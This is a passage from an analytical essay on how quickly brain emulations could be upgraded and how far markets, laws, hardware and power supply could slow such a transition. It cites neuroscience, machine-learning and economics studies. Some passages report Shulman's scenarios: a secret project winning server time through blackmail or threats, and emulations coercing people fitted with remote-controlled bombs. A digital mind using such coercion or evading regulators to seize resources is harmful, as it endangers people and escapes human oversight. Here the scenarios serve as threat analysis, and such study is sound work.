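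Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* objected to the predicted drop. One suggested that building the first emulation looks like more work than improving it partly because researchers have already broken the task of building it into many smaller problems. Nobody has done this for improving an emulation, so that work is easy to underestimate. Katja Grace argued that an AI project would already have used most easy improvements on its way to human level. Her argument is weaker for emulations. Developers can shorten the code of a half-working emulation, but they can't tell whether extra neurons make it more intelligent until it works well enough to take a test. Any easy gains from changing the mind would therefore probably remain when the first emulation succeeded.

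A fast emulation could build up expertise quickly without any change to its brain. But Bostrom points out that it would inherit human limits on memory, so it would gain little from reading a whole library if it forgot the early books before it reached the later ones. It might need changes to its architecture before it could keep learning indefinitely. For an emulation that lives through centuries, those changes could matter more than a higher score on an intelligence test.

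He thinks recalcitrance may rise again later, partly because new scans would add less and less. He thinks a single scanned brain might capture most of the economic benefit, since each copy can train in a different field. Politics could raise or lower recalcitrance, as governments might restrict experiments on emulations or drop their restrictions under competitive pressure.

Even a successful upgrade would not guarantee another. Good's intelligence explosion requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Chalmers's example of how this could fail, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the halving continues, all the upgrades together raise intelligence by about 21%. An emulated engineer 21% more able than the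 best human would be extremely valuable, especially in a million copies, but Chalmers's definition of superintelligence requires a far larger gap.

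## What do experiments on brains and artificial networks show about upgrading?

Chalmers's figures were only an illustration. Nobody knows how much the first change to an emulated mind would raise its ability, or whether a second would raise it further. The nearest evidence comes from living brains and trained artificial networks. Biologists and doctors have altered brains with drugs, electricity and genes, but their tools reach only a small part of what goes on inside. Computer scientists can read and rewrite every connection in an artificial network, as engineers could in an emulation, but these networks work very differently from brains.

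Studies of people usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (typical spread) of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.2 on an IQ test would be 3 points.

### Do bigger brains think better?

Natural differences in human brain size offer a rough parallel to Bostrom's suggestion of adding neurons to an emulation. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means one predicts the other perfectly.) Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 0.10 to 0.37, mostly in the mid-0.20s.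 The first study to use brain scans had reported 0.51, but later estimates were mostly much lower. A review, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, cites a single sample of 18,426 people with a correlation of 0.276, so the estimate no longer depends much on how researchers combine small studies.

Brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10% of the average. A brain 10% larger than average is therefore associated with an IQ about 3.6 points higher (0.24 × 15). If this relationship were entirely causal and held far outside the normal range, a brain 50% larger would add about 18 points.

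Some of the relationship between brain size and intelligence is probably causal. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,289 people using Mendelian randomisation, which treats the genetic variants people inherit by chance as a natural experiment. The results indicate that a larger surface area in one part of the prefrontal cortex raises intelligence. But size is clearly not the only factor. Men and women differ substantially in average brain size but hardly at all in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

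People with large brains also grew up with them, so their extra neurons formed connections over two decades of development and learning. Neurons that an engineer added to an adult emulation would start with no connections. The correlation is therefore better evidence about a mind that grows up in software with a larger brain than about an adult emulation with added neurons.

### Stimulants in healthy people

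Stimulants are the closest thing to tuning that healthy people can try today. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of rested adults, most of whom took tests about two hours after a single dose. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) had an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, had an effect of 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had none. Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

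Most jobs are harder than these tests. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults the same three drugs and a placebo, each in a separate session, without telling them which was which. In each session they attempted knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. On the drugs they worked longer and moved more items in and out, but chose slightly less valuable sets. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Their choices also became more random. People who made above-average progress per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

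Brain scans suggest an explanation. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, used data from a large study of American children. Taking stimulants was associated with better test scores in children with ADHD and with better grades in those who slept too little, but not in well-rested children without ADHD. It was also associated with changes in brain networks for wakefulness and reward that resembled the effects of a longer night's sleep. Parents and doctors had decided who took the drugs, so this was not an experiment. But the researchers found the same main changes when they scanned five healthy adults with and without methylphenidate.

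An owner who starts every copy from a rested and motivated state, as Shulman proposed, would therefore already get much of the benefit of stimulants. But drugs are much less precise than changes made in software, and chemists developed them to treat illness. Bowman and colleagues' result also suggests that an engineer who judged altered copies by their effort, or by simple attention tests, might choose changes that made them worse at difficult work.

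### Stimulating the brain directly

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil outside the head to make neurons fire in a chosen part of the cortex. Several groups have aimed it at areas with strong links to the hippocampus, a deep brain structure essential for remembering events. *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory* (Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies with 1,009 people, some healthy and some with memory disorders or other conditions. The average effect on memory for events was 0.44. When the stimulation came before learning and the test required people to recollect details, the expected effect was 0.66. The effect on attention, language and other abilities was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

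A weaker technique, transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), passes a small current through the scalp, usually while the person practises a task. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 trials in healthy adults that compared real with fake stimulation during the same training. Real stimulation improved performance on the practised tasks, with an effect size of 0.42. On working-memory tasks people had not practised, the effect size was 0.13, which could be due to chance. The trials varied in quality, and only one of the 40 sets of results had a low risk of bias.

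Memory prostheses go further and write signals into the hippocampus. Researchers test them in epilepsy patients who already have electrodes there for medical reasons. A computer records the patient's neurons during successful learning, models how activity in one part of the hippocampus drives activity in another, and stimulates the second part with the pattern the model predicts. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, the first human trial improved memory by about 35% in eight patients.

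A later trial, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), had mixed results. The researchers gave 14 patients a fixed pattern of brain stimulation for each of five kinds of picture, such as animals or tools. Memory improved significantly in nine of the 67 combinations of patient and picture type and worsened in five. When the researchers used the pattern for the wrong kind of picture, memory improved in seven and worsened in nine. Nearly all the gains from the correct patterns were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The four patients with normal memory who received it on both sides did not improve on any kind of picture. With so few trials per patient, each comparison had only about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect.

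An emulation would remove the practical problems. The prosthesis could stimulate through at most 16 channels, and each patient completed about 112 trials. An engineer could write to every neuron in an emulated hippocampus and repeat the experiment a million times. A pattern from one brain may also help another. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that patterns recorded from trained rats improved the performance of untrained ones. If human patterns transferred in the same way, an improvement found in one emulation might work in others.

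Even so, these techniques have mostly improved one kind of memory, often in people whose memory was poor, and none of the results resembles a general increase in intelligence. *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects* reports an even narrower effect, in which stimulating the amygdala of eight patients helped them recognise objects the next day, but not scenes.

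### Smarter mice

Animal experiments allow much deeper changes. The best-known example involves the NMDA receptor, which helps strengthen a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active at about the same time. One of its components, NR2B, keeps the receptor open for longer, and young animals have more of it than adults. Tang, Shimizu and colleagues (1999), in *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, bred mice with extra NR2B in the forebrain. As adults, these mice were better than ordinary mice at recognising objects, remembering where they had received a shock, and finding a hidden underwater platform. Wei and colleagues later found that such mice were also more sensitive to lasting pain.

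For an emulation, this would mean changing a single setting, provided that the model includes the receptor. *KL1 Domain of Longevity Factor Klotho Mimics the Metabolome of Cognitive Stimulation* describes a similar change that works in a fully developed brain. In normal adult mice, a fragment of the protein klotho strengthened synaptic plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with experience, and improved performance on cognitive tests.

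Cells other than neurons matter too. Han and colleagues (2013) put human glial progenitor cells into the brains of newborn mice. *Human astrocytes* describes how the cells spread through the cortex and hippocampus and grew into astrocytes, support cells that are larger and more complex in humans than in mice. The mice had stronger signals between neurons and learned better, according to *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models*. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, which reports a later experiment with human glia, says that such transplants are very complex and that the results need cautious interpretation. If the effect is real, a brain model of neurons alone may leave out something that helps people learn. Including glia would make emulations more expensive but would also give engineers more to adjust.

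The experiments closest to adding neurons use ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have. It increases the number of progenitor cells, which divide to produce the neurons of the cortex. Switching it on briefly in embryos doubled the pool of these cells in mice and nearly tripled it in ferrets, according to *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*. Marmoset fetuses with the gene developed a larger cortex, with folds that are normally absent at that age. The experiment covered only fetuses, so it could not show whether the animals would have been more intelligent. Mice that carried the gene permanently kept a larger cortex into adulthood and did better on cognitive tests, according to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*.

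That last result is encouraging for upgrades because the growing brain wired up the new neurons by itself, so nobody had to design the extra connections. But engineers could therefore imitate the change only by simulating a childhood. Tests for mice also measure simple learning, which may be a poor guide to ability in mathematics or engineering.

### Many genes, each with a small effect

Many genes influence human intelligence, so engineers have no single gene to copy. Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018) compared the genomes of 269,867 people and found 205 regions associated with intelligence. Together, the variants they measured predicted at most about 5% of the variation in intelligence between people.

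A simple model shows why this still leaves a lot of room for improvement. Suppose 1,000 genes affect intelligence equally, and each has a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the average person has 1,000 helpful copies out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone with more helpful copies than 999 people in 1,000 has only about 1,070. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above the average.

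The effects might stop adding up long before that point, so this figure is not a forecast. It does mean that the most gifted people who have ever lived used only a small part of the variation that already exists. But as with brain size, most of this variation probably acts while the brain is growing.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why humans have not already evolved that way. If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer. The trade-offs may have changed since our ancestors' time. The enhancement may benefit people without helping them leave more descendants. Or evolution may have been unable to produce it, for instance because every intermediate step would have been harmful.

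There is an excellent answer of the first kind for larger brains. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neither limit applies to an emulation, but at the 2026 memo's price of $40,000 an hour, a brain 10% larger would cost about $4,000 an hour more. Enlarging the brains of ten emulations by that much would cost as much as running an eleventh, so it would be worth the money only where ten slightly better minds are more valuable than one additional ordinary mind.

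The third kind of answer applies to attached software modules, since no series of small mutations leads from a brain to a brain with a built-in calculator. The second kind applies to a mind that happily did abstract work all day, because our ancestors had little use for such a mind and it might have ignored predators and children.

Simple tuning does worst on this test. A single mutation can change the strength of a receptor, so evolution has had many opportunities to produce such changes, and many would have required almost no extra energy. NR2B illustrates the problem, because the mice that learned better also felt more pain. An emulation might avoid the added pain, since an engineer could change the receptor only in regions that don't process pain. But the easiest changes for engineers to make are also the ones most likely to have already arisen and been selected against.

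### The growth of human brains

Yudkowsky draws a more optimistic lesson from evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging it if each addition had brought much less benefit than the one before. But brains kept growing for millions of years and produced a species that could build cities and rockets. Yudkowsky infers that improving a mind did not become steeply harder anywhere between the chimpanzee level and ours, and he sees no reason why it would just above our level.

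The main objection is that much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from culture. A person who grew up alone in a forest would invent very little. In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that the important change came when our ancestors became able to share what they learned, which let knowledge accumulate over thousands of generations. Emulations would already have language and libraries, so they could not gain that ability a second time. Yudkowsky can reply that a brain has to be good enough to learn a culture and add to it, but we still wouldn't know what an even better brain would gain.

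The figures for people also suggest that size was not the main cause. If every 10% of extra brain volume added 3.6 IQ points, the increase from chimpanzee to human size would add about 46 points. Most people with an IQ 46 points below average can talk, which no chimpanzee can do. Either comparisons within one species greatly understate the value of size, or the brain's organisation changed in ways that mattered more. The second possibility is less promising for an engineer who can add neurons but doesn't know how to reorganise them.

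### Editing simulated flies and worms

Researchers can already edit simplified models of small nervous systems. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the fruit fly's wiring diagram to build a model of its brain with more than 125,000 simple neurons. They switched neurons on and off in the model to predict which ones control feeding and grooming, then checked predictions in live flies. Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed and rearranged connections in a simulated worm to see which ones it needed to crawl normally.

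Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, used a similar method on a simulation of the fly's nerve cord, which controls its legs. They activated different neurons leading down from the brain until they found some that produced a walking rhythm. Then they removed neurons for as long as the rhythm continued, which left a core circuit of three.

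This is useful evidence that full access lets people quickly find out which parts of a nervous system do what, even when they start with little more than a wiring diagram. But all three projects removed, activated or rearranged existing parts. None was an attempt to make an animal more capable, and the models could not learn, so we cannot learn from them whether added neurons would become useful with experience.

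### Editing trained artificial networks

Researchers have changed artificial networks in almost every way proposed for emulations. A large language model consists of dozens of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, adds its own contribution and passes the list on. Because all the layers use the same list, engineers can insert a copy of one without reducing the model's output to nonsense. The enlarged model usually needs more training before it beats the original. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LESA*, predicted the settings of each new layer from its neighbours, and the enlarged model then needed less than half as much further training as with earlier methods.

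Engineers can also run a model's existing layers more than once. Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Encode, Think, Decode*, trained a small model to repeat some of its middle layers several times before answering. Its scores on two maths tests were 28% and 36% higher than the original model's, although it was no larger.

Artificial networks can be merged, which has no equivalent in brain surgery. In *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2025) took one model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at maths, and used an evolutionary algorithm to try many ways of blending their connection strengths. On maths problems in Japanese, the original models scored 10%, 18% and 30%, and a blend of the same size scored 52%. Such merging works best when the models descend from a common ancestor, as these three did. Copies of a single emulation would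 also share an ancestor, so if one copy studied law and another chemistry, engineers might be able to merge them. That would save years of study, but the merged emulation would not necessarily think better.

Trained networks tolerate some damage surprisingly well. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models could lose up to half their layers, with a little retraining, before their scores on question-answering tests collapsed. Yet *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that deleting a single number out of billions could leave a model unable to write sensible text. If emulated brains were similar, most small changes would be harmless but a few would be disastrous, and engineers would have to run tests to tell them apart.

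Distillation reduces the computing power needed for an ability without raising the best level of performance. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek reported that a medium-sized model scored 73% on a difficult maths competition after learning from the answers of a much larger model that scored 80%. The same medium-sized model scored only 47% when it learned by trial and error instead.

However, trial and error produced the largest gain in that paper. DeepSeek's large model improved from 16% to over 70% by attempting problems whose answers a computer could check. None of the structural changes described above helped as much, and adding or repeating layers worked well only with further training. Changing an artificial network's structure mostly creates room for improvement through later training.

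Engineers can train artificial networks effectively because they can calculate how a small change to each connection would affect the network's answer, then adjust all the connections at once. Brains learn in other ways, but an emulation is a program, so in principle engineers could do the same calculation on it. In *Jaxley*, Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) did this for detailed models of neurons with up to 100,000 adjustable parameters. A human brain has more than a billion times that many synapses. If the method worked at that scale, engineers could train an emulation directly on a task instead of altering copies blindly and testing the results. They could also erase much of the person, because nothing in the calculation protects memories or values that don't affect the score on the task.

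### How strong is the evidence for each size of upgrade?

There is good evidence for small upgrades, meaning a clear gain in one ability, such as memory, or the equivalent of a few IQ points overall. TMS has an average effect size of 0.44 on memory even though it acts from outside the skull, and several unrelated changes make mice learn better. An engineer with access to every synapse should be able to do at least as well. The main doubt is whether the gains would add up, since two changes that each improve memory may do so in the same way.

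A moderate upgrade would add 15 to 45 IQ points, enough to take a very able person slightly beyond anyone alive. The genetics of intelligence and the mice with a larger cortex both suggest that better brains are possible, but both involve changes during growth. Nobody has raised the general intelligence of a healthy adult by anything like this much. Moderate upgrades therefore seem likely in the long run, perhaps through emulations that grow up in software, but doubtful in the first years after a scan. A simulated childhood of 20 years would take four years at 5 times human speed and about a week at 1,000 times.

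The evidence is weak for large upgrades, which would put an emulation as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. The main evidence is Yudkowsky's argument about brain growth, which the role of culture undermines, and the success of training in artificial networks, which may not carry over to a copied brain. Evolution's failure to produce such minds is only slight evidence against them, because many limits on brains would not apply to software.

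An emulated mouse would be a much better test. If engineers could make one learn many different tasks faster than any living mouse, without years of redesign, moderate upgrades to human emulations would look far more likely to come early.

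## How far could markets, laws and physical production slow the transition?

An upgrade that works in a laboratory has little effect elsewhere until regulators allow it, customers buy it and factories build enough machines to run it. Hanson expected these steps to determine how fast the whole transition happened. Shulman thought a determined project could get around most of them.

### Hanson's market scenario

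"Emulations Go Foom", Hanson's opening post on emulations in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, first considers when investors would fund them. An emulation that costs more than any human wage has little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson thought society might gain from a project with a 1% chance of success even at a price of a trillion dollars. Nobody would fund it at that price, because investors would keep only a small part of the gain and would struggle to tell a sound proposal from the many crazy ones. Once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade, and later groups would learn from their mistakes.

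Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and the news would bring its rivals enormous investment. The leader would work on cutting costs and start selling emulations once they were substantially cheaper than human workers in some profession whose members it could scan. Selling would risk leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. Sales would still grow slowly at first, because getting regulatory approval, learning how to market emulated workers and persuading firms to reorganise around them might each take months or years.

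These delays would give rivals time to catch up. The first group to emulate a person might not be the first to sell emulations, and the first to sell them might not be the first to make them very cheap. Success would depend on thousands of small production details and on good relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators. Hanson also expected information to leak. He thought humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations, whereas farmers and industrialists had neighbours who could copy theirs. The leading firm might therefore make trillions, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but neither would take it over. The world economy would settle into a faster growth rate, and within a few years it might speed up again or reach the ultimate limits to growth.

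AI has so far been about as leaky as Hanson expected emulation to be. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that a handful of companies dominate the American industry, but that open-source models, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly and seem to be gaining market share.

### An economy that doubles every month

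Hanson bases his forecast of the new growth rate partly on history. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum), he estimated that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years in the industrial era, which is 60 times as fast. *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) extends the pattern to a third transition, in which the economy would take less than a decade to start doubling every month or faster. *The Age of Em* forecasts doubling times of less than a month, in an era that lasts a year or two. A year of monthly doublings would multiply output about 4,000 times, which would take 180 years at today's rate.

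History gives only weak support for such a specific number. Hanson has only two earlier transitions as evidence, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. A second sixtyfold acceleration would give a doubling time of three months.

Hanson's economic argument is stronger. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he explains that factories can make machines quickly but not human workers, and a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than one with 500. An emulation is a worker that a factory can make, so the economy could grow as fast as manufacturing allows. Hanson adds that computers may improve as people make and use more of them, so a faster-growing economy would also get better computers sooner.

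In that talk, Hanson assumes competition and light regulation and describes the economy after the transition has settled down, so his forecast of monthly doubling is for a world where most friction has already gone. When an audience member asked whether such growth might tear society apart, he answered that "how fast we can handle growth limits how fast growth can be".

This limit might not trouble the emulations. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, a month feels like 83 years, so it would experience slower growth in Hanson's economy than people do today. Human judges, regulators and customers would have only a month to adapt to the same changes.

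### Shulman's ways round the market

The delays Hanson describes apply to a project that sells emulations to the public. The project in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* keeps its emulations for its own research, so it would not need customers or marketing, and it might not need regulatory approval. It would still need a lot of hardware, and Shulman suggested several ways to get it.

State funding is the simplest way around market constraints on the transition. Shulman expected any government that learned of a cheap emulation method to seize it under national security laws and supply the server farms itself. The law would then speed up the transition. In the comments on Hanson's post, he wrote that governments were less likely to let private groups develop emulation freely than to let them own nuclear missiles. Hanson replied that firms and countries would adopt emulation because it is profitable,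 as they do with any other technology that cuts costs.

A project without government backing could rely on the online sales of books and games that Shulman imagined. It could sell abroad through an existing company it had bought, and its emulations could also earn money over internet calls. The emulations' software would never leave the project's own computers, so foreign regulators would have no emulation to approve.

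His last suggestion was to secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives and ask for time on their server farms. A very fast emulation could prove it existed by immediately writing a complex text on any subject they chose. The project could then use promises, blackmail or threats to get them to agree. In 2026 the demonstration would prove nothing, because any language model can do the same.

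Cost is a bigger problem for a secret project. When copying an engineer first becomes cheaper than hiring one, each emulation still costs about as much as a person. At $200 an hour, a million emulations working day and night would cost $1.75 trillion a year. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts all American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year. Selling novels and games online would not cover the cost of the emulations, and few billionaires could lend that much.

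A government could pay this cost, or take over the hardware without paying. A private project could afford it if computing had become very cheap before the first emulation worked. At $2 an hour, the same million would cost $17.5 billion a year. Shulman's plan is therefore realistic for a large state or for a project that starts with a large hardware overhang. A private group with early, expensive emulations would have to sell them and would face all the delays Hanson described.

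### Why one slow input holds back the rest

Even a project with unlimited emulations could run short of other things. Economists describe this problem with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. If the inputs are thinking, X, and physical work, Z, and they have equal weight, a common choice is

Y = (½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is ½, the formula simplifies to

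Y = 2XZ / (X + Z)

If X and Z are both 1, output is 1. Multiplying thinking by 1,000 raises output to 2,000/1,001, or just under 2, and even an infinite amount of thinking would not raise it above 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with half the work stuck at its old speed. Other values of σ give very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
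|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

Two economists at Stanford, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a value of 0.3. Their model divides the economy into tasks that are all essential. They call these tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output just as the weakest link limits a chain. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output would be multiplied by

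(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 1%. All desk work might be a third of GDP, and machines that did all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by 19%. Even if machines could do 95% of everything infinitely well, output would rise less than fourfold.

Jones supports the argument with history in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). According to Conversable Economist's summary, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. Electricity, engines and antibiotics did not change that long-run rate either.

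These results depend heavily on σ. The 19% gain from perfect desk work becomes 50% if σ is ½ and nearly 240% if it is ¾. Historical estimates of σ come from economies where people did the thinking, and emulations might find new ways to replace physical work with planning.

### Could emulations do the slow tasks too?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is slow mainly because human workers improve slowly, by about 0.5% a year, and people still have to do some of the essential tasks. In one simulation, machines improve as fast as they have across private business as a whole, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In the other, every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In that case, growth eventually falls back to the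 rate at which people get better at those tasks.

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas real firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding digital workers whose stock grows through investment, which could relieve the shortage of human labour, though he admits that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Another critique, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

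Emulations could do nearly all desk work. The remaining bottlenecks would be physical work, processes that take a fixed time, and jobs where the law requires a living person or customers insist on one.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. An emulation with a good enough robot body could do the rewiring, and perhaps the night shift if the patient accepted it. People would probably keep professional sport, because spectators want to watch people, but the rest of the economy could still be automated.

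Hanson disagrees with Jones and Tonetti less than their growth rates suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can do every essential task. Hanson assumes that emulations and their robot bodies can do almost all of these tasks, so the dispute is largely about how soon factories could supply those bodies.

### Factories, power and robots

Once machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly they can produce more machines. If an economy invests a share i of its output, each dollar of capital yields b dollars of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually, then

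growth rate = i·b − 0.05

Jones and Tonetti start with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so b is 0.4. If emulations replaced every worker and nothing else changed, an economy that invested half its output would grow by 15% a year and double in a little under five years. That would be very fast by today's standards, but far slower than Hanson's forecast.

Doubling every month requires b to be about 17. The economy's machines and buildings would then have to produce their own value in about three weeks, roughly 40 times as fast as now. Running them day and night instead of 40 hours a week would increase output about fourfold. The remaining tenfold increase would have to come from cheaper or more productive equipment. Emulated engineers could design this equipment quickly, but they would have to build and test it at the pace of physical machinery.

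Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise predicts that growth through robots and factories will start later than growth in AI software and be slower. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, that chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and that robots probably take one to four years to double. The delay before growth starts is longer for robots because they have to build more robots, while an owner can copy software as soon as it works.

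People could do the manual work in the meantime. In the comments on Hanson's post, Shulman imagined emulations directing humans who wore cameras, microphones and remote-controlled bombs to make them obey. Even without coercion, good instructions might make an unskilled person much more useful on a building site. But the number of people would stay fixed, so their manual labor would become the scarce input.

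Electricity would severely limit how many early emulations could run. A million emulations on the hardware used for today's fastest brain simulation, at 2.2 megawatts each, would need 2.2 terawatts, more than half of the electricity the world now generates. Better hardware could cut this enormously, but factories would have to make it first. If a new chip factory takes three years to build and equip, and emulated planners save one year on design and paperwork, the factory still takes two years to start producing chips.

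The present AI boom shows what happens when investment grows faster than factories can increase production. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and that their demand has pushed up prices, including those of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues also found steep price rises in direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. Memory is likely to be one of the main hardware bottlenecks for emulations too, so a sudden rush to run them would probably raise its price long before supply increased.

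Large sums do get things built eventually. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that $10.3 trillion will be spent on data centres, power systems and chips from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the American economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. But even with that much spending, the buildout would take eight years, far longer than a takeoff that lasts months.

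### What AI has done to the economy so far

AI is the best available test of how quickly an economy changes when machines learn skilled desk work. AI has improved very fast. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year, and they report that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

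The economy has changed much less. The same paper, mostly completed in June 2026, reports that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. It also reports small, mixed effects on jobs and small effects on productivity. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the rise came before generative AI could have caused it.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%. The effect is small largely because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes to imports.

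His estimate covers only the effects of this spending and of rising share prices, so it does not measure how useful AI is. It excludes productivity gains, which he thinks are beginning to appear, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Slow adoption and weak links would both produce this pattern, and their effects can't be separated using these figures. The figures also don't show whether the gains will grow later or stay small. Carollo and colleagues, writing only three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, think large and lasting productivity gains are likely in the end. But the figures do show that machine ability can advance rapidly without a visible effect on national output within a year or two.

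Firms might adopt emulations faster than they have adopted AI. Managers often have to redesign a job before an AI tool saves much time, whereas an emulated accountant who already knew how offices operate could take over a colleague's desk work. But lawmakers would have to decide whether an emulated accountant was a person, an employee or a piece of property, and cautious firms might wait for that decision.

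### Friction outside the laboratory and research inside it

AI's slow spread through the economy is much weaker evidence that research will be slow. A developer doesn't need a regulator's approval or a customer's trust to use its own system on its own work. Its staff already understand the system, and one management team can reorganise them around it. Carollo and colleagues cite AI coding tools that speed up AI research, even though most firms elsewhere have barely started using AI.

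In an open letter of July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the letter and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed it.

Rules that apply only to sales could therefore leave the public, and perhaps the regulators, far behind. If a laboratory made three years of progress in a single year, which Davidson and Houlden thought probable for AI software, a product that regulators spent a year examining would be three years out of date when they approved it. Hanson's approval process would have delayed the product's release without slowing the research.

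Research still depends on the outside world for chips, electricity and the money to buy them. So far, investors have provided that money well before the economy as a whole shows much benefit. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. If slow adoption eventually disappointed investors, the laboratories would find it harder to pay for hardware. In Furman's model, an end to the boom would cut American growth by about half a percentage point in the first year. The effect on the laboratories would be far larger, but they might already have automated much of their research by then.

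An AI company can also follow Hanson's plan and Shulman's at the same time. The leading developers both sell their models and use them for research, so sales help pay for the chips that the research needs. An emulation project would have good reason to do the same.

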